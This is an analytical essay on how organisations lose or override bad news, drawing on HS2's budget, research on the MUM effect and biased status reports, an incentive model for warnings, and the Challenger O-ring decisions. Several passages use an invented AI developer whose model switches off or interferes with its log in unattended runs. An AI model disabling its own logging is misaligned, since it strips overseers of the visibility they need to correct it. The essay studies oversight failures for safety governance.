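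4. Once they have committed themselves, the difficulties force them to find solutions they would never otherwise have looked for.
5. Those solutions are usually good enough to make the project worth its real cost.

Hirschman concluded that ignorance of the difficulties leads people to do worthwhile things they would otherwise avoid. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, whose planners relied on nearby bamboo forests. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, but the managers found other supplies. The engineer Ove Arup similarly thought that people would probably never have built the Sydney Opera House if they had known its cost from the beginning.

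Hirschman's hiding hand argument requires that benefits typically turn out to be much larger than planners forecast. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, and it actually costs 150. Had they known the cost, they would have refused, so their ignorance made a difference. But the project is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed 150, far above the forecast. If they had forecast benefits of 300, they would have gone ahead even knowing the true cost, and their ignorance would not have affected the decision.

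In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg called the idea "unfounded and corrupting". He reported that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, exceed their budgets. Rail projects on average cost 44.7 per cent more than planned and attracted 51.4 per cent less demand. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 projects, compared with the 11 Hirschman had studied. The principle implies that benefits typically exceed forecasts by enough to make up for the extra costs, but Flyvbjerg found that projects more often had extra costs and disappointing benefits. In a later reply to critics, he accepted that the hiding hand exists, but estimated that it occurs in about a fifth of projects.

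Thiel and Grabher summarise two attempts to settle the dispute. Kristian Kreiner argued in 2020 that Hirschman and Flyvbjerg have incompatible ideas of what a project is. Flyvbjerg sees people carrying out an existing design, which makes it fair to compare the result with the forecast, whereas Hirschman sees them discovering what they are building as they go, with the forecast only a starting point. In 2022, Lavagnon Ika and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views, arguing that ignorance leads to success in some projects and failure in others.

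Kreiner has a point about benefits that no forecast includes. A database that compares actual and predicted passenger numbers will not record what managers learned about running a mill. But if Hirschman's supporters may count any later benefit as a success, it is hard to see what could prove them wrong. The compromise that Ika and colleagues propose is probably true, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether to ask for a better estimate, since she cannot tell in advance which kind of project she has. Flyvbjerg's result is more useful to her because she can predict the likely outcome from it when she knows nothing else. But his data cannot show whether people who knew the truth would have built nothing or built something better instead.

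### Why the argument does not carry over to safety

Even if Hirschman is right about cost, his reasoning gives little support to a developer who would rather not test. The hiding hand depends on people discovering the difficulties while they can still solve them. A builder who hits unexpected rock notices it right away and has time to redesign the tunnel. A defect in a product may stay hidden until it injures someone, and no later fix will undo the injury. The argument is also about ignorance at the start of a project, and a team about to release a model doesn't need encouragement to begin. If difficulties make people inventive, as Hirschman believed, the team should look for them before release.

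In Hirschman's argument, a project's unexpected benefits make up for its unexpected costs. That reasoning is weaker when the benefits and costs go to different people, especially if those who might suffer had no say. Taxpayers who never chose a railway still pay for its overruns, but a government can spread that cost over millions of people and give them the railway in return. It cannot spread the harm of a fatal accident that way, and the people who enjoy a product may not be the ones it hurts.

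The hiding hand does apply to one kind of project, where failure would destroy only equipment. For example, engineers who test an experimental rocket over an empty sea may learn faster if they underestimate its problems.

### HS2: a budget with the worst left out

High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway that Britain is building between London and the West Midlands. The government created and fully funds HS2 Ltd, the company responsible for the work, and the Department for Transport oversees it. In early 2020, ministers issued the Notice to Proceed, in effect the final decision to invest. According to Sir Stephen Lovegrove's government-commissioned inquiry, *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), the published estimate for this part of the line was then £44.6 billion, and by 2026 its upper end had reached £82.2 billion, both in 2019 prices. In the mixture of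 past and present prices that the government now uses, the range is £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reports that services on the full line will start between 3 and 13 years later than the department expected in 2020. The case is not evidence about safety, but it shows in detail how a project can be approved despite a large gap in knowledge, even when everyone involved admits to being uncertain.

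Lovegrove describes HS2 Ltd as poorly placed to know whether the line would cost more than it had estimated. He does not report that the company knew a higher figure and concealed it. HS2 Ltd had no internal audit department, and the government agency that audited it flagged some issues but missed the major problems with cost and schedule. One director told a review in 2019 that the papers for board meetings were "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess". A second review in 2021 found little improvement. Some directors and officials believed they were not receiving proper information, because figures shifted and the same question got different answers. Several people also told Lovegrove that the board did not feel able to challenge the executives in the usual way. He says the directors had become advocates of high-speed rail, when their job was to say what the line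 would cost.

Officials' final advice to ministers, dated 21 January 2020, said they "cannot be confident that the costs of HS2 will not rise further". It also said the budget included enough money for unforeseen costs to cover the increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects. Ministers could infer that they had to worry only if HS2 performed as badly as the worst quarter of those projects. Lovegrove considers this falsely reassuring, because nobody could make such comparisons reliably with the information available at the time. He would have preferred officials to state whether they had low, medium or high confidence in each estimate, as intelligence agencies do.

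Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, an earlier inquiry into HS2, explains how the department set its budget. It started with an estimate of £35 billion and added £5 billion to set HS2 Ltd a target of £40 billion, which past projects suggested the company had a 50 per cent chance of meeting. It then added another £5 billion to raise the chance to 75 per cent. The resulting total of £45 billion was about 29 per cent above the estimate. If HS2 had matched the average overrun that Flyvbjerg reported for rail projects, it would have cost about £51 billion. This difference suggests that ministers should have asked which projects the officials considered comparable. It does not prove that the forecast was miscalculated, because a few very large overruns can raise the average above what three-quarters of projects cost, and the department may have used a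 different set of projects.

Stewart's main objection is that the chosen probabilities were too optimistic. He suggests aiming for 70 per cent for the target and 95 per cent for the total. Alexander Budzier, whose firm supplied the forecast, argues instead in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* (2026) that the initial estimate was too low because it relied on immature designs, hopeful assumptions and long lists of exclusions. An exclusion is a cost that an estimate leaves out, for instance because someone else is supposed to pay for it. The budget excluded inflation, which exceeded 11 per cent in 2022.

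Budzier has an obvious interest in blaming the estimate rather than his firm's percentages, but his arithmetic is correct. Suppose a complete estimate would have been £50 billion instead of £35 billion. Adding the same 29 per cent would have produced a budget of about £64 billion. Leaving £15 billion out of the estimate would have left the budget more than £19 billion short, and the contingency would have looked just as prudent. Stewart supports Budzier on this point, writing that the initial costs in the main construction contracts were driven down to what people thought was affordable, while the government's retained risks grew to cover the exclusions and assumptions. He also mentions a desire to present an "affordable cost" to get the project through its approvals.

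Flyvbjerg uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Thiel and Grabher class this as produced ignorance, because someone's decision leaves the people approving the project knowing less. Honest optimism leads to the same low estimates, so a low estimate does not prove intent. Flyvbjerg points out that overruns have stayed high throughout the 70 years of available data, and people who were merely mistaken should have learned something by now. But a new team that has never built a railway can repeat an old mistake in good faith, and HS2 Ltd was a new company. To prove misrepresentation, an investigator would need a second, less favourable set of figures or a message asking someone to lower the cost estimate. Lovegrove saw no reason to doubt the civil servants' integrity, but that is little evidence about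 the estimates made by contractors or HS2 Ltd.

Lovegrove found that officials told ministers about alternative projects but did not set out alternative ways of delivering HS2, including a delay to construction while HS2 Ltd looked for other designs or contracts. This may have been the most consequential gap in their advice. Ministers had to decide whether to proceed without seeing what waiting would have cost or saved. Stewart found that people put schedule before cost throughout the project, partly because they believed delay was expensive and partly because they feared it would lead to cancellation. He understands that only 4 per cent of the design was complete when the government took the project to Parliament in 2013. He thinks a more realistic cost estimate then would have led people to consider alternatives to such a fast line. If so, ignorance prevented planners from comparing the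 project with a cheaper one, rather than saving a good project from their timidity, as Hirschman would have hoped.

In January 2020, Lord Berkeley, the vice-chair of a panel reviewing HS2 for the government, published a dissenting report that doubted both the official costs and HS2 Ltd's ability to manage the work. His higher estimates came in time to be considered, and they proved much closer to the eventual cost than the ones ministers used. The rest of the panel had questioned him at length and rejected his conclusions as unfounded. Lovegrove agrees that there was good reason to doubt his method, and some of the later increases had causes that Berkeley had not identified. His figure alone was therefore a weak reason to cancel the railway, but together with the incomplete design it justified asking for a better estimate before signing.

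HS2 Ltd formally told the department in autumn 2022 that it could not keep to its target, and a year later that the cost would probably exceed the whole budget. By then construction was well under way. Cancelling the railway now would cost almost as much as finishing it, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *What went wrong on HS2*. In May 2026, the government acknowledged in its *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* that past estimates of cost and schedule had been "clearly inaccurate".

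A safety assessment can fail in the same way as this budget. Suppose the invented developer tests its model only on supervised tasks, estimates a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and doubles the figure to be cautious. The 2 per cent still includes no allowance for unattended work, which the tests did not cover. The executive can see this only if the team lists what it left out next to the number.

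## How bad news is lost on its way up

A list of what the tests left out helps an executive only if someone writes it and several managers pass it on. Each manager may have a reason to hold it back or tone it down, and that reluctance alone can stop a finding. Some information is also lost because departments divide up the work and lose sight of each other's results, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

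### The mum effect

People are less willing to pass on bad news than good news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, short for keeping mum about unpleasant messages (Park, 2007, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*). In their experiment, a participant learned that another volunteer should phone home to hear either good or bad news. When the two met, participants told the volunteer more readily that the news was good than that it was bad.

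According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their study to exclude the obvious reasons for silence. Participants had no history with the recipient, had not caused the news and could expect no reward or punishment for delivering it. An employee reporting a fault in her own company's product usually has such reasons to stay silent, so the laboratory result may understate her reluctance.

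Tesser and Rosen suggested three motives for withholding bad news: concern for oneself, concern for the recipient, and a wish to follow the norms of the group. An evaluator may fear for her job, but she may also feel sorry for a team lead who has been working every weekend, or know that nobody at the company raises problems in the last week before a launch. A rule against retaliation addresses only the first of these.

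*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) tested whether people pass on bad news when nobody they know is watching. The experimenters deliberately left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, and counted how many came back. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important. This is discouraging for safety findings, because the important ones most need to get through.

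Bad news seems more likely to be lost when people report it to someone who outranks them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2012) cites several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information when communicating with their superiors. At least one of the researchers who did these studies saw this as self-protection.

### What people say they would report

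The management researchers Jeff Smith and Mark Keil and their colleagues have spent years studying why people keep quiet about failing software projects. As with HS2, the harm is mostly wasted money and missed dates.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, used a three-step model of whistle-blowing. An employee who knows of a problem first judges whether someone ought to report it, then whether she is responsible for doing so, and finally decides whether to speak. Their experiments varied how much damage would follow if she said nothing and how much wrongdoing she had seen. According to Park, the model explained 24 per cent of the variation in willingness to report.

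Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. They confirmed that people who think someone ought to report a problem internally feel more responsible for doing so. But a stronger sense of responsibility made people less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command in the original study, and more reluctant in the replication. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals and new laws may have changed attitudes between the two studies. Given these conflicting results, a company can't assume that staff with a strong sense of duty will tell their managers.

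Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested the effect of a deadline. They asked students to imagine finding major defects in a program that their company had promised to deliver to a customer in either one month or twelve. The defects were either in the student's own part of the program or in a part built by an outside supplier. The researchers told students that, in this scenario, they could lose their jobs if they reported the problem and turned out to be responsible for a delay. The analysis covered the 159 students who finished and passed the checks.

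Students were more willing to report when the supplier was at fault. Those who saw the situation as more urgent also felt more strongly that someone should report the defects and that they were personally responsible for doing so. Urgency had no direct effect on willingness. Based on multiplying the coefficients along the two indirect paths, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived urgency went with a small increase in willingness to report, about 0.12 standard deviations.

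These results don't refute the idea that deadlines keep people quiet, because they are a poor guide to what people do when only their warning would delay a launch. Students with one month left knew that the defects would soon delay delivery whether they spoke or not. But a frontier model that sometimes switches off its log can launch on time if nobody reports the problem, so the report itself causes the delay. The experiment also changed how close the deadline was, but not the consequences of missing it.

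The students also only said what they would do. Their average willingness to tell the boss immediately was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is more candour than surveys of real projects suggest.

### What project managers put in their reports

In 2007, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace published a survey asking software project managers how often, and in which direction, they biased their status reports. According to Kelly's *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, the main finding was that managers biased their reports 60 per cent of the time, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This means more than 40 per cent of reports were too optimistic and fewer than 20 per cent too pessimistic. An executive who knows these rates still cannot correct a particular report, because she does not know whether it is optimistic, pessimistic or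 accurate.

Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith (2009) studied how the executive who receives a project manager's reports can encourage selective reporting. The executive's power, the manager's trust in her, and how well she communicated affected it directly. Her familiarity with software development, and whether she and the manager belonged to the same organisation, had indirect effects. An executive who receives misleading reports may therefore be able to improve them by changing her own behaviour.

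Misreporting also depends on the manager's character and the kind of project. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* draws on 14 studies, including a survey of about 250 people working on projects for state governments. Respondents with higher career ambitions or a greater appetite for risk were more likely to misreport. Companies may well choose such people to run a difficult launch. In a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, Anandasivam and Premm found that biased reports were more likely when a project was large, important and weakly controlled. These surveys depend on people admitting to misleading their superiors, so they may underestimate how common this is.

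MIT Sloan Management Review also describes the launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which barely worked when it opened on 1 October 2013. The project had cost $630 million, and its test schedule left little time to find faults. An outside consulting firm reportedly gave a clear warning in late March, six months before the launch, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April. Yet some members of Congress, who were supposed to oversee the project, said they were told as late as September that it was on track.

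Iacovou told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who do not take warnings seriously risk creating "a climate of silence", in which employees become even more reluctant to bring bad news.

### Few reports need not mean few problems

In 2010, the psychologists Tahira Probst and Armando Estrada published a survey of 425 workers in dangerous industries, who described more than two unreported accidents for every one they had reported. In 2013, Probst and Maja Graso published a survey of about 200 copper miners. Miners who felt more pressure to produce had more negative attitudes towards reporting accidents, had more accidents, and left more of them unreported.

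Pressure may have left more accidents unreported simply by causing more accidents, rather than by silencing the miners. Suppose miners always report 40 per cent of accidents. A team with ten accidents leaves six unreported. If pressure doubles the number of accidents to 20, the team leaves 12 unreported, though its members are no less honest than before. The miners' attitudes are better evidence of silence, but the same miners described the pressure, their attitudes and their accidents, and someone unhappy at work may answer every question gloomily. Bad management could also cause both pressure and silence. A stronger study would follow the same workers as production targets changed and compare their reports with an independent record, such as clinic visits. The existing surveys make it plausible that pressure causes silence, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

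Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals shows that a count of reports can mislead. She compared eight units in two hospitals and found higher rates of detected errors in units with better leadership and teamwork, the opposite of what she had expected. A colleague who did not know the results then visited the units and judged how openly staff talked about mistakes. The more open units tended to have more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to discuss their errors, rather than more careless.

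The study covered only eight units, and better teams might also have noticed more errors or treated sicker patients. Even so, an executive who praises departments for having few safety findings may be rewarding the ones that keep quiet. She can check by having outsiders test the same product. If they find 20 faults and the department had already reported eight of them, it is reporting about 40 per cent of the faults. A department that had reported 18 of the 20 would be doing its job much better, even though its higher count would make it look worse.

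### Four managers and a second route

A chain of managers can be unreliable even when each manager is fairly reliable. Suppose an evaluator's finding has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on unsoftened with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The probability that it reaches the executive intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

A safety officer who hears from the evaluator directly and reports to the executive would provide a second route. Suppose he also passes on a finding with probability 0.8 and acts independently of the managers. The finding is then lost only when both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.2, or 0.12, so the probability that it arrives rises to 0.88. Without him, each of the four managers would have to pass on about 97 per cent of findings unsoftened to match this.

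This improvement depends almost entirely on the safety officer's independence from the managers. If he passes on a finding that they have stopped with probability *r*, the executive hears of it with probability 0.41 + 0.59*r*. With independent routes, *r* is 0.8. But suppose his bonus depends on the same launch date as the managers' bonuses, and he passes on only one in ten of the findings they stop. The probability that the executive hears of a finding is then 0.47, hardly better than the 0.41 without him.

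The company may not notice if its safety officer holds back the same findings as its managers. Most findings do not threaten a launch, so over a year he may well pass on eight out of ten. To find out whether he provides a real second route for bad news, the company has to look at the findings that the managers held back and count how many he reported.

A second route can help less if employees are less willing to speak up about a problem when several of them know about it. Maryland Smith (2019) summarises three studies that found this effect, including experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe to speak and thought it would make a difference. If adding the second route lowers everyone's probability of passing on the finding from 0.8 to 0.7, the finding still arrives with probability 0.77, so the route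 remains worthwhile.

Executives may also ignore bad news that reaches them. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* describes a "deaf effect", in which people ignore bad news if the person reporting it lacks credibility or isn't responsible for reporting it. An internal reporting channel will therefore work better if someone has a formal duty to use it and their pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

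### Paying for a warning

Even managers who relay everything they hear can pass on only what the first person reports. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) model what an employer would have to pay an employee to report bad news honestly, though their model is about profit rather than safety.

An employer offers a contract to an employee, who then decides how hard to work without her being able to observe his effort. He privately learns the probability that the project will succeed, which is likely to be higher if he worked hard, and tells her a figure that may be false. She then decides whether to cancel the project. If it continues, she eventually earns *G* or loses *B*, and they both see which. If she cancels it, she earns and loses nothing.

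If the manager never cancels the project, she doesn't have to pay the employee extra to be honest. She can pay him the same bonus for success whatever he predicted, so he has no reason to lie. She can still use his warning, for example by licensing a rival technology in case the project fails.

Cancelling changes his incentives. Suppose she pays a bonus only for success. Even if he thinks the project has just a 10 per cent chance, he is better off saying that all is well, because a small chance of a bonus is better than none. To make him speak, she has to pay for the warning as well. If *z* is the probability of success below which she cancels, the pay for a warning has to be

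*w*(warning) = *w*(failure) + *z* × [*w*(success) − *w*(failure)].

If the project's chance of success is exactly *z*, the employee is indifferent between giving a warning and staying silent. If the chance is lower, he prefers to warn. An employee who gives a warning therefore earns less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one who stays silent and whose project fails.

Paying for warnings also weakens the incentive to work hard, because an employee who does little can collect the warning payment when the project goes badly. If the employer then cancels the project, nobody can find out how it would have turned out, so she loses her only evidence of his effort. To keep him working hard, she has to offer a larger bonus for success.

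An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose success earns the employer £600,000 and failure loses the same amount, so the employer breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success. Working hard costs the employee the equivalent of £10,000. If he does not work hard, every probability of success from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If he does, the probability is the higher of two such random draws, which averages two-thirds. Bonuses come on top of a fixed minimum wage, which is zero in this example. The model gives the following results.

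| Employer cancels if the chance of success is | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning | Average cost of bonuses and warnings | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | £60,000 | None | £40,000 | £160,000 |
| Below 35% | £83,500 | £29,200 | £56,900 | £182,300 |
| Below 50% | £120,000 | £60,000 | £85,000 | £165,000 |

Once the employer hears that a project has a 40 per cent chance of success, she expects to lose £120,000 by continuing, before paying any bonus, so she should cancel it if she considers that project alone. But if she cancelled every such project, she would have to pay so much more to get honest warnings and hard work that her average profit would fall. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that an employer who wants high effort should let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money.

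She also has to keep her promise. When the 40 per cent project arrives, she will be tempted to cancel it, and an employee who foresees this will not believe the 35 per cent rule. If she cannot bind herself, the only believable rule is to cancel below 50 per cent. In the example, suppose working hard costs the employee £12,000 instead of £10,000. Cancelling below 50 per cent would then earn her £148,000, less than the £152,000 she would earn by never asking for warnings. If she could bind herself to the 35 per cent rule, she would earn about £171,000.

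One solution is to let the employee decide whether to cancel the project. If the manager offers him the same three payments, he will cancel at exactly the point where she would have promised to. Another solution is for the manager to be too busy with other projects to interfere. Levitt and Snyder give the example of moving a team to a separate site with its own budget.

They had no systematic data to test the model with. Their evidence is a set of examples, such as honour codes that treat people more leniently if they own up, and police forces where severe punishment for mistakes encourages officers to protect themselves from blame.

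### Where safety findings break the model

The advice to cancel fewer projects assumes that the employer bears the whole loss. Suppose that failure in the example also does £1.8 million of harm to people outside the company. The break-even chance of success, *B*/(*B* + *G*), then rises from 50 to 80 per cent for society as a whole, but the employer still earns most by cancelling only when the chance of success is below about 35 per cent. Levitt and Snyder's result does not justify releasing a product that may injure strangers.

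In the model, everyone also sees the outcome before the employer pays the employee. In practice, a dangerous product can look like a success for years. Suppose an employee thinks a product has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product has only a 10 per cent chance of visibly harming someone before the company pays bonuses. If he keeps quiet, he has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the bonus for success. The company would have to pay him 95 per cent of that bonus for a warning, which would leave him little reason to work hard. Paying bonuses several years later would help, because more of the failures would be known by then.

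Employers in the model cannot pay less than a minimum wage, so they cannot fine someone for hiding bad news. A government can impose a fine, and the threat of one reduces the reward needed to get people to report bad news, as long as hiding it is likely to be discovered.

A safety warning does not have to end the project. If a company postpones a launch, it can still finish testing the original version and learn how well the employee did his work. Levitt and Snyder expect milder interventions, such as adding resources, to weaken incentives too, but only to the extent that the interventions hide how the project would have turned out without them. A company that keeps the original version and its test results can therefore reward a warning with less harm to the employee's incentive to do good work.

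The biggest difference is that the employee in the model both does the work and knows how it is going, while an evaluator usually did not build the product she tests. Levitt and Snyder point out that independent auditors are valuable because they have no reason to hide bad news, and a company can likewise pay an evaluator the same whatever she finds. This protection weakens if she has already approved the product, because an auditor who discovers he missed something has a reason to conceal it. It also does nothing about the four managers above her. If their bonuses depend on the launch date, it is their contracts that need to reward a warning.

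## Accepting a known problem step by step

Paying managers to pass on warnings helps only if someone acts on them. Engineers documented damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters for more than four years before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger. Their managers knew about the damage and kept approving flights.

### Risk acceptance, drift and concealment

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a known problem. It can be a waiver (formal permission to depart from a requirement), a changed limit or an allowance in a budget. Suppose the invented AI developer releases its model after the head of safety signs a statement accepting interference with the log in up to 15 per cent of unattended runs. His stated reason is that staff also monitor network traffic. He may be wrong, but the executive can read his reason and reject it.

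Normalisation of deviance is Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Suppose the next model interferes with the log in 9 of 40 runs, and the head of safety raises the limit to 25 per cent. He records this decision as carefully as the first, but his only new reason is that the last release happened to do no harm.

Raising the limit can also lead to structural secrecy, in which an organisation loses information without anyone hiding it. If the company's release reports list only results outside the limits, the nine runs no longer appear in them once the limit rises. In concealment, a person withholds a finding so that someone else will not learn of it, for example by deleting the nine runs before the executive asks for the data. The executive does not know about the runs in either case, so to tell the two apart,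 an investigator needs evidence of what the head of safety knew and intended.

### The damaged seals

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between the cases to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup for the first, and putty shielded both from the heat. Similar rings sealed the joint with the nozzle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Commission's report traces how they responded when gas did reach them.

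| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under test pressure, a joint opened by up to 0.052 inches instead of closing | Thiokol expected no significant problem and kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | The review before the next flight did not discuss it |
| 1982 | Tests convinced managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then granted a waiver |
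| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Managers accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, gas passed the first ring in two field joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas eroded the second ring | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

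Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected from the start. In October 1977 Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his superior signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

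In 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that it had a backup but its complete failure could kill the crew. According to the same document, the backup might not work once pressure in the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum. Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982, and headquarters approved the waiver the following March, a week before the next flight. Yet people kept relying on the backup. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals in most cases. In February 1985 the top-level flight review still gave "redundancy" as a reason for accepting the damage.

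The limit on erosion also moved. The original standard allowed none. After the damage of February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. This left a margin of about 5 per cent. In 1985, a nozzle joint showed erosion of 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that this ring could not seal, which a leak test had missed because its pressure was too low. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints was suspect too. NASA had treated the result as a problem with one joint, but it was also evidence against the method NASA used to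 declare the other joints safe.

Mulloy's remedy was to run the leak test at higher pressure, which made it more reliable. But the test air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joint from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 88 per cent. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known the test could contribute to the damage.

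### How the problem dropped out of the reports

A launch constraint was an open problem that had to be resolved, or explained well enough to justify flying, before the next launch. NASA's rules required Mulloy's constraint to be reported to the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center, one level above Marshall, but the manager apparently never learned of it. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although work on a repair had barely begun. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said that this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request, but because of the entry, nobody raised the constraint at the final reviews.

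Other information disappeared as the reports became shorter. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol wrote in an 18-page analysis that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the rings. Nine days later, the version for headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature. Arnold Aldrich, who was managing the shuttle programme by the time of the accident, told the Commission that the booster project did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly reports that came to his office. Money for new test casings also bypassed him, going directly from headquarters to Marshall. Normalisation had made this structural secrecy worse, because people no longer reported damage they considered normal.

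On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall did give NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage, and they recommended continuing flights while speeding up work on a repair. The Commission judged that this history should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next launch. Because headquarters had been briefed, the decision to keep flying was closer to overriding a safety finding than to suppressing one.

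### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They raised concerns in a call with NASA at 5.45 pm Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the Commission that he had heard only "questions and issues", and he decided not to take the matter higher.

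A second call began at 8.45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

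Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason and the other managers relied on tests in which rings with 0.125 inches cut away had still sealed, and on the second ring being in position to seal if the first was slow. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". At about 11 pm Thiokol recommended the launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

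About half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the headquarters official in charge of space flight), the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had also not known about the launch constraint and its six waivers. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 am that some people at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled, but he was outside the chain of command for the launch. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger lifted off. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

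### The flights missing from the comparison

During the second call, someone pointed out that gas had also passed a first ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. Managers compared temperatures only for flights with damage, and these temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern.

The Commission also included the flights without damage. It counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA had lost the boosters from one of the warm flights at sea, leaving 19 to inspect. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights were among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

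That calculation is less decisive than it looks. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints, so the test might explain some of the damage. Among the 15 flights after that change, the Commission's table of flights shows damage on all four cold ones and two of the 11 warm ones, which would happen by chance about once in 91 times. The calculation also covers only field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. If nozzle joints are included, the table shows damage on 10 of the 19 warm flights, and the probability of a chance pattern across all 23 flights rises to about 1 in 9.

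The engineers also had physical evidence. In a bench test at 100°F, a squeezed ring kept contact as the metal moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when Thiokol stopped the test. Together with the field-joint record, this was a strong reason not to launch at a temperature 22 degrees lower than for any previous launch. NASA and Thiokol both had access to the individual results, but neither had ever made the full comparison, so nobody was hiding the finding that mattered most that night.

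### The Commission and Vaughan

The Commission concluded that the decision process was seriously flawed and that waiving launch constraints had compromised safety. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to Marshall's official history, *Power to Explore*, the Commission's verdict was that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

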